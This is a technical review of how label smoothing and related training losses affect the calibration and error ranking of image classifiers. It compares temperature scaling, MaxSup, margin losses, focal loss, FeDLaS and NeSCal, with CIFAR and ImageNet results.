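Temperature scaling can change which of two images has the higher confidence, even though it can't change the class a network predicts for either. Suppose that for one image, the second-highest logit is 2 below the top, and the other classes are so far below that they have almost no effect. For a second image, nine classes are tied at 4.3 below the top logit. At T = 1, the confidences are 88% for the first image and 89% for the second. At T = 2, they are 73% and 49%, so the first image now ranks far higher instead of slightly lower.

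In practice, temperature scaling has little effect on the ranking. When Zhu and colleagues fitted T on held-out images, the ranking got slightly worse, and even the T that gave the best ranking on the test images improved it only negligibly. Training on one-hot labels and then applying temperature scaling can therefore correct most of the overconfidence and keep nearly all of the original ranking. This is a stronger argument against smoothing than the comparisons of corrected ECE, which depend on small details of the method.

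The ranking can also worsen when a network is trained on one-hot labels. In a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10, AUROC fell late in training while accuracy kept rising. Zhu and colleagues reduced this problem by combining sharpness-aware minimization with stochastic weight averaging, which averages the network's weights from several points late in training. Both methods favour flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss.

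| ResNet-110 | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, both methods | ECE, ordinary training | ECE, both methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.8% | 93.8% | 4.14 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.0% | 87.2% | 15.71 | 3.41 |

All four networks were trained on one-hot labels. A method can therefore improve calibration substantially without ranking right and wrong predictions less well, so the worse ranking under smoothing seems to come from smoothing itself rather than from better calibration.

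### Why the penalty treats right and wrong answers differently

Xia and colleagues attribute the harm to how smoothing changes the gradient of the loss. As the decomposition showed, smoothing adds a penalty on the true class's logit. When the network classifies a training image correctly, that logit is also the largest, and smoothing adds α(1 − 1/K) to the gradient with respect to it. When the network is wrong, the largest logit belongs to another class, and smoothing adds −α/K. With ten classes and α = 0.1, these terms are +0.09 and −0.01. Smoothing therefore pushes the largest logit down when the prediction is right and slightly up when it is wrong.

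Smoothing adds these changes to the ordinary gradient. On a misclassified image, the ordinary loss still pushes the wrong top logit down, usually much harder than smoothing pushes it up. Smoothing puts extra pressure towards lower confidence on the images the network gets right.

There is an obvious objection. The smoothed probabilities keep the same order as the true ones, so a network that learned them exactly would rank its answers just as well as before. Xia and colleagues reply that networks don't fit all images equally well. Suppose a network gives two kinds of image the same confidence, but its predictions are really 95% likely to be right on the first kind and 60% likely on the second. Averaged over the possible labels, smoothing adds

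α(1 − P_error) − α/K

to the slope of the top logit, where P_error is the chance that the prediction is wrong. That is 0.085 for the first kind of image and 0.05 for the second. The more reliable predictions get the stronger push downwards, and can end up ranked below the less reliable ones. The difference is proportional to α, which fits the finding that stronger smoothing does more harm.

Xia and colleagues compared trained networks' right and wrong predictions at the same softmax confidence. As expected, the wrong predictions had larger top logits on average in networks trained with label smoothing, while there was little difference in networks trained with one-hot labels. They found this on ImageNet, on street scenes, and with a DenseNet on CIFAR-100.

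The argument is less complete for CIFAR than for ImageNet. A large network can classify every CIFAR training image correctly before training ends, which leaves no wrong training predictions for smoothing to treat differently. The imbalance must then come from earlier in training or from how the network generalizes to new images. Xia and colleagues note that they analyze training gradients but measure the effect on new images, and they interpret the agreement between the two as a sign that the effect carries over. That is plausible, but the loss of variation within classes, which is how Zhu and colleagues explain the harm, may also contribute.

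### How the harm grows with α

Most of Xia and colleagues' experiments use images larger than CIFAR's. They trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet. They also trained a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel, on street scenes from Cityscapes. Only α varied between the runs they compared. They left out training methods that mix images and labels, because those also soften the targets.

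On ImageNet, smoothing slightly lowered the error rate when the network answered nearly every image. As the networks abstained on more images, the smoothed ones soon had higher error rates than the one-hot ones, and the gap was larger at higher α. To meet a 1% limit on the error rate, every smoothed network had to abstain on almost all images. In one street scene, the one-hot and smoothed networks both labelled part of a pavement as road, but only the smoothed network was very confident.

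The researchers then added about 51,000 sketches of the ImageNet classes to 40,000 ordinary test photographs. The networks had trained only on photographs, so they should do worse on the sketches. The table shows how many of the 9,088 most confident answers, a tenth of all answers, were wrong.

| α | ResNet-50, all mistakes | ResNet-50, on sketches | Vision transformer, all mistakes | Vision transformer, on sketches |
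|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 168 | 74 | 125 | 35 |
| 0.1 | 470 | 296 | 260 | 102 |
| 0.2 | 774 | 549 | 357 | 161 |
| 0.3 | 905 | 647 | 548 | 294 |

At α = 0.1, the ResNet-50 made almost three times as many confident mistakes as with one-hot labels, and four times as many on the sketches. The transformer's confident mistakes doubled. The larger increase on the sketches supports the idea that smoothing does the most harm where the network fits the data poorly.

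Smoothing also worsened the risk-coverage curve of the CIFAR-100 DenseNet and didn't improve the network's accuracy. Smoothing did less harm on two small tables of customer data, perhaps because such data is easier to fit, though those tests had few errors to measure.

These results may explain why earlier surveys of public ImageNet models found that, for some of the most accurate ones, confidence scores were surprisingly poor at separating right predictions from wrong ones. Xia and colleagues checked the training recipes and found that many of these models were trained with label smoothing, which is so common on ImageNet that papers sometimes don't mention it.

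### Repairing the ranking after training

If wrong answers have larger top logits at the same confidence, the logits still contain information that the softmax score discards. Logit normalisation, which Cattelan and Silva introduced in 2024, makes use of it. It subtracts the mean from an image's logits and divides them by their overall size:

v'_k = (z_k − z̄) / (Σ_j |z_j − z̄|^p)^(1/p)

The largest v'_k then replaces the softmax score as the measure of confidence. Xia and colleagues tried whole numbers from 1 to 8 for p and kept the one with the lowest AURC on held-out images. The order of the classes within an image stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

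For example, two images in a ten-class problem can both have a softmax confidence of 91%. In the first, the top logit is 4.5 above the other nine, which are all equal. In the second, the top logit is 2.5 above one logit and 6 above the other eight, as might happen with a photograph that looks like both a cat and a dog. Subtracting the mean logit gives top logits of 4.05 and 5.05. With p = 2, the normalised scores are 0.95 and 0.81, so the second image now ranks clearly below the first, even though its top logit is larger.

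In Xia and colleagues' main experiments, normalisation greatly improved how well smoothed networks ranked right predictions above wrong ones, bringing them close to networks trained on one-hot labels. It did little for the one-hot networks, where the top logit adds hardly any information once the confidence is known. The CIFAR-100 DenseNet followed the same pattern. The smoothed networks' logits therefore still contained at least some of the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones, and much of the harm came from how softmax reduces the logits to a single score.

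The repair needs labelled held-out images, and the normalised score is not a probability, so anyone who also needs calibrated confidence has to convert it. Xia and colleagues also considered a negative α, which would reverse the imbalance during training, but found that it can make training unstable. The wrong classes then have negative targets, so the loss can fall without limit as their softmax probabilities approach zero.

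### Penalising the largest logit

Zhou and colleagues reach a related diagnosis by splitting the smoothing penalty into two parts. One sums the distances from the true class's logit to all the lower logits, and the other to all the higher ones:

(α/K) Σ_lower (z_y − z_m) + (α/K) Σ_higher (z_y − z_n)

The second part is zero when the prediction is right, but when the prediction is wrong it is negative, and it lowers the loss more the further the wrong logits rise above the true one. Zhou and colleagues call this part error amplification. For example, if a photograph of a dog gets logits of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck, and α = 0.1, the first part adds 0.033 to the loss because the dog logit is above the truck logit, and the second subtracts 0.067 because the dog logit is below the cat logit.

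Their alternative, MaxSup, penalises the largest logit instead of the true class's:

α (z_max − z̄)

In the example, this adds 0.167 to the loss whether the photograph shows a cat, a dog or a truck. The slope on the largest logit is α(1 − 1/K) for both right and wrong predictions, which removes the imbalance that Xia and colleagues describe.

Zhou and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet to test the two parts of the penalty separately. Accuracy was 74.2% with one-hot labels, 75.9% with smoothing, 76.0% with only the first part of the penalty, 73.6% with only the second, and 76.1% with MaxSup. The accuracy gain therefore came from the first part, and removing the second from ordinary smoothing made almost no difference.

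On CIFAR-100, MaxSup had the highest accuracy for all four networks, with standard deviations between 0.06 and 0.25 points.

| Network | One-hot | Smoothing | MaxSup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.16% | 77.05% | 77.82% |
| ResNet-50 | 78.69% | 78.88% | 79.15% |
| ResNet-101 | 79.11% | 79.19% | 79.41% |
| MobileNetV2 | 68.06% | 69.65% | 69.88% |

They also tested a ResNet-50 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. ECE was 26.0 points with one-hot labels, 15.8 with smoothing and 14.5 with MaxSup. Their text instead gives 17.4 for smoothing and 14.8 for MaxSup, which doesn't change the order. NLL was lowest with smoothing, at 1.48, compared with 1.77 for MaxSup and 1.82 for one-hot labels. The error rates were nearly equal.

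None of these results measures ranking, since Zhou and colleagues report neither AUROC nor AURC. The theory predicts that MaxSup would separate right answers from wrong ones better than smoothing does, but this remains an open question. There is reason to expect a modest effect on CIFAR, because the two penalties are identical on every image the network classifies correctly, which late in training may be nearly all of them.

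### Detecting unfamiliar images

Detecting unfamiliar images differs from catching mistakes because a photograph of a house number belongs to no CIFAR-10 class. When Mukhoti and colleagues tested how well networks distinguished house numbers and noisy photographs from ordinary CIFAR-10 images, networks trained with smoothing did worse in three of four comparisons, both before and after temperature scaling.

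Without temperature scaling, the Wide-ResNet's AUROC on house numbers fell from 96.82% with one-hot labels to 84.63% with smoothing, while the ResNet-110's rose from 61.71% to 68.68%. The ResNet-110 result is the clearest case in which smoothing helped, but that network performed unusually poorly with one-hot labels, and even with smoothing it scored far below the smoothed Wide-ResNet. The large difference between the two one-hot networks suggests that the results depend heavily on the architecture or the training run, so four comparisons are too few to support a general rule.

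We also cannot infer the ability to catch mistakes from the ability to detect unfamiliar images, or the reverse. Xia and colleagues tested the energy score, a popular measure for detecting unfamiliar images that depends mainly on the largest logit. It was much worse than softmax confidence at catching ordinary mistakes on ImageNet, and smoothing made it even worse. They did not test how smoothing affects the detection of images from unknown classes, and left this for future work.

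## Other soft targets and smoothing that adapts to the image

Plain label smoothing uses the same α for sharp and blurred photographs and spreads it equally over the classes, however similar they are. Its drawbacks may come from this uniformity rather than from soft targets themselves. Researchers have therefore tried more informative targets, smoothing that varies by image, and losses that keep one-hot labels but discourage high confidence. Most of these methods beat plain smoothing in the papers that introduced them, but tuning all the methods equally and applying temperature scaling removes much of the advantage.

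### One ambiguous photograph

Suppose a CIFAR-10 photograph is labelled "cat", but 30 out of 50 people see a cat and the other 20 see a dog. A network gives "cat" a score of 60%, "dog" 38% and each of the other eight classes 0.25%. The slope for each logit is again the score minus the target.

| | Cat | Dog | Each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's score | 0.600 | 0.380 | 0.0025 |
| One-hot target | 1 | 0 | 0 |
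| Smoothed target (α = 0.1) | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Human target | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Slope, one-hot | −0.400 | +0.380 | +0.0025 |
| Slope, smoothed | −0.310 | +0.370 | −0.0075 |
| Slope, human | 0 | −0.020 | +0.0025 |

Smoothing affects this network almost as a one-hot label does. It pushes "cat" up and "dog" down until the network gives "cat" a probability of 91%, though only 60% of people call the animal a cat. The human target barely changes the scores. For a clear photograph that all 50 people recognise as a truck, the human target for "truck" is 1, while the smoothed target is still 0.91.

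If the human shares are the true probabilities, the smoothed target is 31 points too high on the ambiguous photograph and 9 points too low on the clear one. The smoothed target for "cat" would average 0.55 over many photographs like the ambiguous one with mixed labels, which is much closer to the true probability. But a network that memorises its training images fits each label separately rather than their average.

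### Sharing α by class similarity

Liu and JaJa (2020), in *Class-Similarity Based Label Smoothing for Confidence Calibration*, keep α fixed but give more of it to classes that resemble the true one. The true class gets 1 − α, and each wrong class k gets α s_k, where

s_k = exp(−β d_k) / Σ_{j≠y} exp(−β d_j)

Here d_k is the distance between class k and the true class y, rescaled so that the distances from each class have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. With β = 0, every wrong class gets the same share, as in plain smoothing. With β = 2, a class one standard deviation closer than average gets e² (about 7.4) times the share of an average class.

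The results depend on the distance measure. Liu and JaJa tried differences in pixels, differences in the codes from an autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs images), and distances between class names in a word model trained on Wikipedia. The table gives ECE on CIFAR-100 in percentage points, with α = 0.1 for all smoothed networks.

| Network | One-hot | One-hot, temperature-scaled | Plain smoothing | Pixels | Autoencoder | Class names |
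|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 16.40 | 2.08 | 2.41 | 2.65 | 1.96 | 1.68 |
| ResNet-18 | 22.96 | 1.98 | 2.35 | 2.76 | 2.02 | 1.74 |
| Small Wide-ResNet | 12.17 | 2.34 | 2.77 | 1.56 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Class names worked best on all three networks. Pixel distances did worse than plain smoothing on two of them, perhaps because two photographs can have similar pixels just because both show a blue background. But the gains from class names on the two larger networks are only 0.6 to 0.7 points, and Wang and colleagues' smoothed ResNet-32s varied by about 0.5 points between runs.

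The method improved the scores of the other classes more, as one would expect. On a version of ECE that covers every class score, using class names cut the DenseNet's error from 8.11 points to 2.98 and the Wide-ResNet's from 5.41 to 1.55. Temperature-scaled one-hot networks had errors of 3.55 and 5.11, respectively. Liu and JaJa don't apply temperature scaling to their own networks, so it is unclear whether doing so would increase or reduce the advantage. Their method also has an adjustable setting, β, that plain smoothing lacks.

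Soft targets based on class similarity can't account for an ambiguous photograph, because every picture of a cat gets the same target, with 0.9 for "cat", however much it looks like a dog.

### Labels from many people

Human judgements vary from image to image. In 2019 Peterson and colleagues released CIFAR-10H, which contains about 500,000 judgements by online workers on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, or about 50 per image. The share of workers who chose each class can serve directly as a training target. Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Confidence-Aware Calibration and Scoring Functions for Curriculum Learning*, note that models trained with this human uncertainty have proved more robust to adversarial attacks, though robustness is a different property from calibration. Adversarial attacks are small, deliberate changes to an image that make a network misclassify it.

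In their own experiments, Ao and colleagues use the human labels more indirectly. They let the smoothing strength depend on how much people agree about image i:

α_i = α + γ h_i

The agreement h_i is the standard deviation of the ten class shares. It is 0.30 when everyone gives the same answer and 0.20 for the photograph that 30 people call a cat and 20 call a dog. The extra smoothing still goes equally to all classes, so "dog" gets no more of it than "truck". If γ is positive, the images people agree on most get the most smoothing, when ambiguous ones like this photograph should get more.

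They also tried a version without human labels, in which h_i is the score that an ordinary network gave the true class. Because only the 10,000 test images have human labels, they trained on those and tested on the 50,000 images normally used for training, which explains the low accuracy. Both networks started from pretrained weights.

| Network | Measure | One-hot | Plain smoothing | Network's own confidence | Human agreement |
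|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | ECE (points) | 11.98 | 7.05 | 5.57 | 5.03 |
| ResNet-34 | Accuracy | 83.50% | 84.78% | 85.37% | 85.60% |
| DenseNet-121 | ECE (points) | 12.51 | 5.48 | 4.37 | 3.97 |
| DenseNet-121 | Accuracy | 82.31% | 82.81% | 83.16% | 83.18% |

Smoothing based on human agreement gave the lowest ECE, but using the network's own confidence gave about three quarters of the same improvement over plain smoothing and needed no annotators. The improvement may have little to do with adapting to the image. People agree on most CIFAR-10 photographs, so h_i is close to 0.30 for most of them, and changing γ mainly changes the average smoothing strength. Plain smoothing with a better α might have done as well.

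### Blending images

Mixup, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, produces soft targets without asking anyone. It superimposes two training images, x_a and x_b, and mixes their labels in the same proportion:

x = λ x_a + (1 − λ) x_b

q = λ q_a + (1 − λ) q_b

Mixup draws λ at random between 0 and 1 for each pair. If λ is 0.6 and the images show a cat and a dog, the target is 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", the same as the human target in the example. But this target is right only because the proportions of the blend are known. Mixup doesn't identify which real photographs are ambiguous, and an unblended image would still have a one-hot label. Any reduction in overconfidence on real images has to carry over from training on the blended ones.

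Thulasidasan and colleagues reported in 2019 that mixup improves calibration. Liu and JaJa confirmed this on CIFAR-100, where mixup had a far lower ECE than one-hot training on all three networks. Compared with plain smoothing, mixup's ECE was slightly lower on the small Wide-ResNet (2.29 points against 2.77), slightly higher on the ResNet-18 (2.70 against 2.35) and much higher on the DenseNet (4.58 against 2.41). More informative targets therefore don't guarantee better calibration than plain smoothing.

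### Penalising only wide logit gaps

Other methods keep the one-hot label and limit when the smoothing applies. The margin method of Liu and colleagues adds a penalty only on logits that lie more than a margin m below the largest one:

−log p_y + λ Σ_k max(0, z_max − z_k − m)

They fixed λ at 0.1 and chose m on held-out images, which gave 6 for CIFAR-10. On a clear training image with equal wrong logits, the loss is lowest when the gap between the correct logit and the others is exactly 6. Only the ordinary loss acts below 6, widening the gap, while above 6 the penalty is stronger and narrows it. A gap of 6 gives a confidence of 97.8%, compared with 95.5% for plain smoothing at α = 0.05, so on such images the margin method resembles smoothing with a higher limit on confidence.

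The method has no effect on the cat-or-dog photograph. The widest gap, between "cat" and each unrelated class, is 5.5, so the penalty is zero, and training on the one-hot label pushes the network towards "cat" at full strength.

Park, Noh and colleagues (2023), in *ACLS*, show that many calibration losses, including this one, change the gradient as if they had lowered the training target for the predicted class and raised it for the others. The methods differ in how large the change is and when they make it. Plain smoothing always makes a constant change, while the margin method makes a constant change only when a gap exceeds m.

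The margin penalty pushes down the logit of the predicted class, despite their objection that the method never lowers that class's target, where overconfidence arises. Every active term in the penalty contains the largest logit, so with λ = 0.1 and nine gaps above the margin, the penalty adds 0.9 to the slope on that logit and subtracts 0.1 from the slope on each of the others.

Their own method, ACLS, squares the excess, so the push grows with the distance beyond the margin:

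λ₁ max(0, z_max − z_min − m)² + λ₂ Σ_k max(0, z_max − z_k − m)²

The first term applies to the predicted class and the second to all other classes. The CIFAR-10 results below are from the two papers, in percentage points.

| Method | ResNet-50, equal width | ResNet-50, equal mass | ResNet-101, equal width | ResNet-101, equal mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 5.85 | 5.84 | 5.74 | 5.73 |
| Plain smoothing | 2.79 | 3.85 | 3.56 | 4.68 |
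| Margin, m = 0 | 3.72 | 4.29 | 3.07 | 3.97 |
| Margin, m = 6 | 1.16 | 3.18 | 1.38 | 3.25 |
| ACLS | 1.12 | 2.87 | 1.36 | 3.25 |

The margin method cut the calibration error of plain smoothing by more than half when measured with equal-width bins, but with equal-mass bins the ResNet-50's error fell only from 3.85 points to 3.18. The 97.8% target lies inside the top equal-width bin, so errors can cancel there, as they do with plain smoothing. Most of the apparent gain on this network probably comes from mean confidence matching accuracy more closely, not from better scores for individual images.

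The margin m also needs tuning. Liu and colleagues describe their method as competitive even when m is poorly chosen, but at m = 20 the ResNet-50 had an ECE of 3.05 points, slightly worse than with plain smoothing. They tuned m on held-out images and used published settings for the competing methods.

ACLS lost its advantage when Bahavan and colleagues trained the same types of network. On CIFAR-10, the margin method again did well, at 1.21 and 1.38 points, but ACLS had 2.32 and 2.22, about twice the values in the original paper. On CIFAR-100, ACLS had 7.05 and 7.09 points, worse than the 5.42 and 6.08 of plain smoothing. Their experiments used a margin of 6 for both datasets. A gap of 6 gives 97.8% confidence with ten classes but only 80.3% with a hundred, so another margin might have suited CIFAR-100 better.

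### Setting the strength for each image

*Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) finds doubtful images, which can then be given more smoothing, by measuring how small a change to the pixels is enough to change the network's prediction. If a tiny change is enough, the image lies close to the boundary between two classes. The network's confidence doesn't help identify doubtful images during training, because it is close to 100% for nearly all training images.

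They sorted test images into ten equal groups by this measure, using a ResNet-29 on CIFAR-10 and a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-100, both trained on one-hot labels. The networks were most overconfident on the images easiest to attack, and ECE was close to zero on the hardest. Label smoothing with the same α for every image would reduce confidence on both groups.

Qin and colleagues therefore give each group r of training images its own smoothing strength, and adjust it after every epoch. Let t_r be the target for the true class, which starts at 1. The update is

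t_r ← t_r − a × (confidence_r − accuracy_r)

where a is a step size and the confidence and accuracy come from held-out images of similar robustness. If a group has 90% confidence but 70% accuracy and a is 0.05, its target falls from 1 to 0.99. It keeps falling until confidence matches accuracy in that group. This treats easy and hard images separately, which a single temperature can't do. It also finds the smoothing strength within one training run. The price is an attack on every training and held-out image beforehand, and the held-out images need labels.

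In the paper's experiments, the method gave better calibration than earlier smoothing methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, particularly on corrupted images. The grouping should matter more for these images because they are more likely to resemble the fragile training images than the robust ones.

FeDLaS, the 2026 method of Bahavan and colleagues, needs neither attacks nor held-out images to set each α. It looks at the features that feed the last layer and adds up their absolute values. This sum, the feature norm, tends to be large for images the network recognises easily. The strength for image i is

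α_i = 2α / (1 + exp(−β g_i n_i))

where n_i is the number of standard deviations by which the feature norm lies above its running average, and g_i is either +1 or −1. With α = 0.05 and β = 4, the value they chose, an image with an average norm gets the usual 0.05. If g_i is +1, an image one standard deviation above average gets 0.098 and one a standard deviation below gets 0.002. If g_i is −1, these two strengths swap. A small added network chooses the sign from the logits, with the aim of correcting overconfidence in one mode and underconfidence in the other.

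| Dataset and network | Plain, equal width | FeDLaS, equal width | Plain, equal mass | FeDLaS, equal mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 3.59 | 1.29 | 4.09 | 2.30 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | 3.07 | 1.56 | 4.18 | 1.92 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 5.42 | 4.29 | 5.72 | 4.20 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-101 | 6.08 | 7.48 | 8.87 | 7.27 |

On CIFAR-10 the improvement is large with both kinds of bin, so it is more convincing than the margin method's improvement. The equal-mass error is about 2 points, against 4 for plain smoothing, which suggests that varying α between images does more than shift the average confidence. On CIFAR-100 the results are mixed. The added network learns only from training images, and when the classifier gets nearly all of those right, they provide little evidence of how confident it should be on new images.

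FeDLaS also works when added to the margin method. It hardly changed the margin method's ECE on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it cut the ResNet-101's ECE from 6.10 points to 4.51. Bahavan and colleagues also tested how well networks distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones, using house numbers and images from the other CIFAR dataset. Plain and margin smoothing always did worse than one-hot training in these tests. Adding FeDLaS to the margin method raised the AUROC for a CIFAR-10 network shown CIFAR-100 images from 77.2% to 84.2%.

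### Using similar images

Horowitz and Gal leave the one-hot labels alone and add a second source of guidance, the network's own predictions for similar images. Their method, NeSCal, finds the ten nearest neighbours of each training image in the network's feature space and adds a penalty on disagreement:

average of −log p_y + λ × average of JS(p_i, p_j)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two sets of scores lie from their average and is zero when they are equal. For the cat-or-dog photograph, the neighbours might include some images confidently classified as cats and others confidently classified as dogs. Their predictions would then act like an extra soft target specific to this image, with no weight on "truck".

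Agreement alone can't make scores accurate, since ten neighbours can all be overconfident. Horowitz and Gal prove that, under simplifying assumptions, averaging two neighbours' confidences can reduce only the part of the error that differs between them. Temperature scaling can later correct much of the part they share. The choice of neighbours also matters. In all three of Horowitz and Gal's control experiments, linking images at random gave a higher NLL than linking similar ones.

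### Focal loss and its inverse

Focal loss, originally a loss for object detection, keeps the one-hot label and reduces the weight of images the network already gets right:

−(1 − p_y)^γ log p_y

Focal loss with γ = 0 is ordinary cross-entropy. Mukhoti and colleagues proposed focal loss for calibration in 2020 and showed that, for γ of at least 1, it is never smaller than KL(q ‖ p) − γ H(p), the ordinary loss minus a bonus for entropy. This bound resembles the confidence penalty but is loose when confidence is high. With a one-hot label, only the true class's term in the entropy counts, and for γ = 3 the bound is lowest at a true-class score of about 63%. Focal loss itself, like cross-entropy, is lowest at 100%.

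What limits confidence in practice is the size of the gradient. Mukhoti and colleagues prove that focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by

(1 − p)^γ − γ p (1 − p)^(γ−1) log p

where p is the true class's score. The inverse focal loss, −(1 + p_y)^γ log p_y, moves the opposite way and gives more weight to easy images. These are the multipliers for γ = 3.

| True-class score | Focal loss | Inverse focal loss |
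|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.29 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.385 | 1.04 |
| 90% | 0.0038 | 5.83 |
| 99% | 0.000004 | 7.76 |

When the correct class scores 90%, focal loss pushes confidence up less than half a percent as strongly as cross-entropy does, so training almost stops there. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-50s that Mukhoti and colleagues trained with focal loss stayed less confident than a cross-entropy network on correctly classified test images, and their loss on misclassified test images rose much less late in training.

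Focal loss also biases confidence scores, but it lowers doubtful scores and in principle leaves clear ones unchanged, whereas label smoothing lowers the clearest scores most. Suppose there are two classes, and 70% of a set of indistinguishable photographs show cats. The "cat" score that minimizes the loss is 68% for smoothing with α = 0.1 and about 56% for focal loss with γ = 3. If all the photographs show cats, these scores are 95% and 100%, respectively. CIFAR networks trained on one-hot labels tend to need the largest corrections below the highest confidences, so focal loss should suit them better.

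The measurements only partly support this. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Liu and colleagues, focal loss had a higher ECE than plain smoothing on both networks (3.90 points against 2.79, and 4.60 against 3.56), but with equal-mass bins the two were almost equal. After temperature scaling, focal loss did better, at 1.34 points against 1.75 and 1.24 against 2.71.

Inverse focal loss pushes confident predictions further up. It can still make sense for calibration if a correction follows, because confident scores that differ between easy and hard images are easier to repair than scores squeezed together. It can also counter underconfidence. According to Park and colleagues, AdaFocal chooses γ for each image from a calibration measure and uses the inverse loss to put more weight on easy images. Bahavan and colleagues found no consistent benefit when they ran it. On CIFAR-10, AdaFocal had an ECE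 of 4.9 and 3.52 points, compared with 3.90 and 4.60 for ordinary focal loss. On CIFAR-100, it had 4.39 and 5.31, compared with 4.81 and 5.13.

### What survives equal tuning and temperature scaling

Researchers who propose a method usually run the comparison themselves, tuning their own method's settings but taking those of competing methods from earlier papers. The baseline for temperature scaling can also be weak. For a one-hot ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues used a temperature of 2.9 and got an ECE of 3.68 points, while Liu and colleagues had reached 2.34 with a higher temperature. Bahavan and colleagues copied the 3.68 into their table, where it makes temperature scaling look worse than plain smoothing.

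Even so, the one-hot networks with temperature scaling had an ECE of 2.93 and 3.06 points on CIFAR-100 in that table, lower than with any of the fifteen training methods that Bahavan and colleagues list, including their own. The other networks were not temperature-scaled, so the table compares temperature scaling with those methods but doesn't show whether they work well together.

Horowitz and Gal compare the methods more evenly. They tuned every method on held-out NLL, chose the training epoch the same way for each, and then applied the same temperature scaling. The comparison includes their own method, but it treats plain smoothing, the margin method and focal loss alike. Lower values are better throughout.

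| Measure | Dataset and network | One-hot | Plain smoothing | Margin | Focal | NeSCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE before correction | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 2.46 | 3.98 | 2.08 | 1.14 | 2.29 |
| ECE before correction | CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet | 2.75 | 1.64 | 2.10 | 0.78 | 2.39 |
| ECE before correction | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 5.90 | 1.39 | 3.84 | 2.73 | 3.95 |
| ECE before correction | CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet | 8.19 | 3.41 | 3.62 | 1.87 | 4.60 |
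| NLL after correction | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.186 | 0.219 | 0.221 | 0.181 | 0.170 |
| NLL after correction | CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet | 0.158 | 0.183 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| NLL after correction | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.849 | 0.895 | 0.856 | 0.845 | 0.794 |
| NLL after correction | CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet | 0.807 | 0.837 | 0.817 | 0.768 | 0.761 |

Before correction, the margin method beat plain smoothing on only one of the four networks, a much weaker result than in the original paper. Tuning on NLL instead of ECE may partly explain this. Focal loss beat plain smoothing on three of the four.

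After temperature scaling, plain smoothing and the margin method had a higher NLL than one-hot training on every network. They also had a higher ECE on the ResNet-50s and the CIFAR-10 Wide-ResNet. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, for example, ECE was 0.64 points for one-hot training, 1.41 for smoothing and 1.52 for the margin method. Allowing moderate logit gaps therefore did not remove the disadvantage of smoothing.

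Focal loss roughly tied with one-hot training on three networks and had a clearly lower NLL on the CIFAR-100 Wide-ResNet, where it was also 1.6 points more accurate. So a loss can discourage confidence without making the corrected scores worse, and the harm seems to depend on how a method lowers confidence. NeSCal had the lowest corrected NLL on all four networks, though its lead over focal loss and one-hot training was negligible on the CIFAR-10 Wide-ResNet. It also ranked right answers above wrong ones better than one-hot training did in all five of Horowitz and Gal's image settings, where plain smoothing usually makes the ranking worse.

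This test did not include class-similarity smoothing, ACLS, robustness-based smoothing or FeDLaS. Of these, FeDLaS has the strongest evidence of a lasting gain, because its equal-mass calibration error on CIFAR-10 fell along with its ordinary ECE. Testing whether the gain lasts would require tuning FeDLaS and its competitors equally, then measuring both NLL and ranking after temperature scaling.
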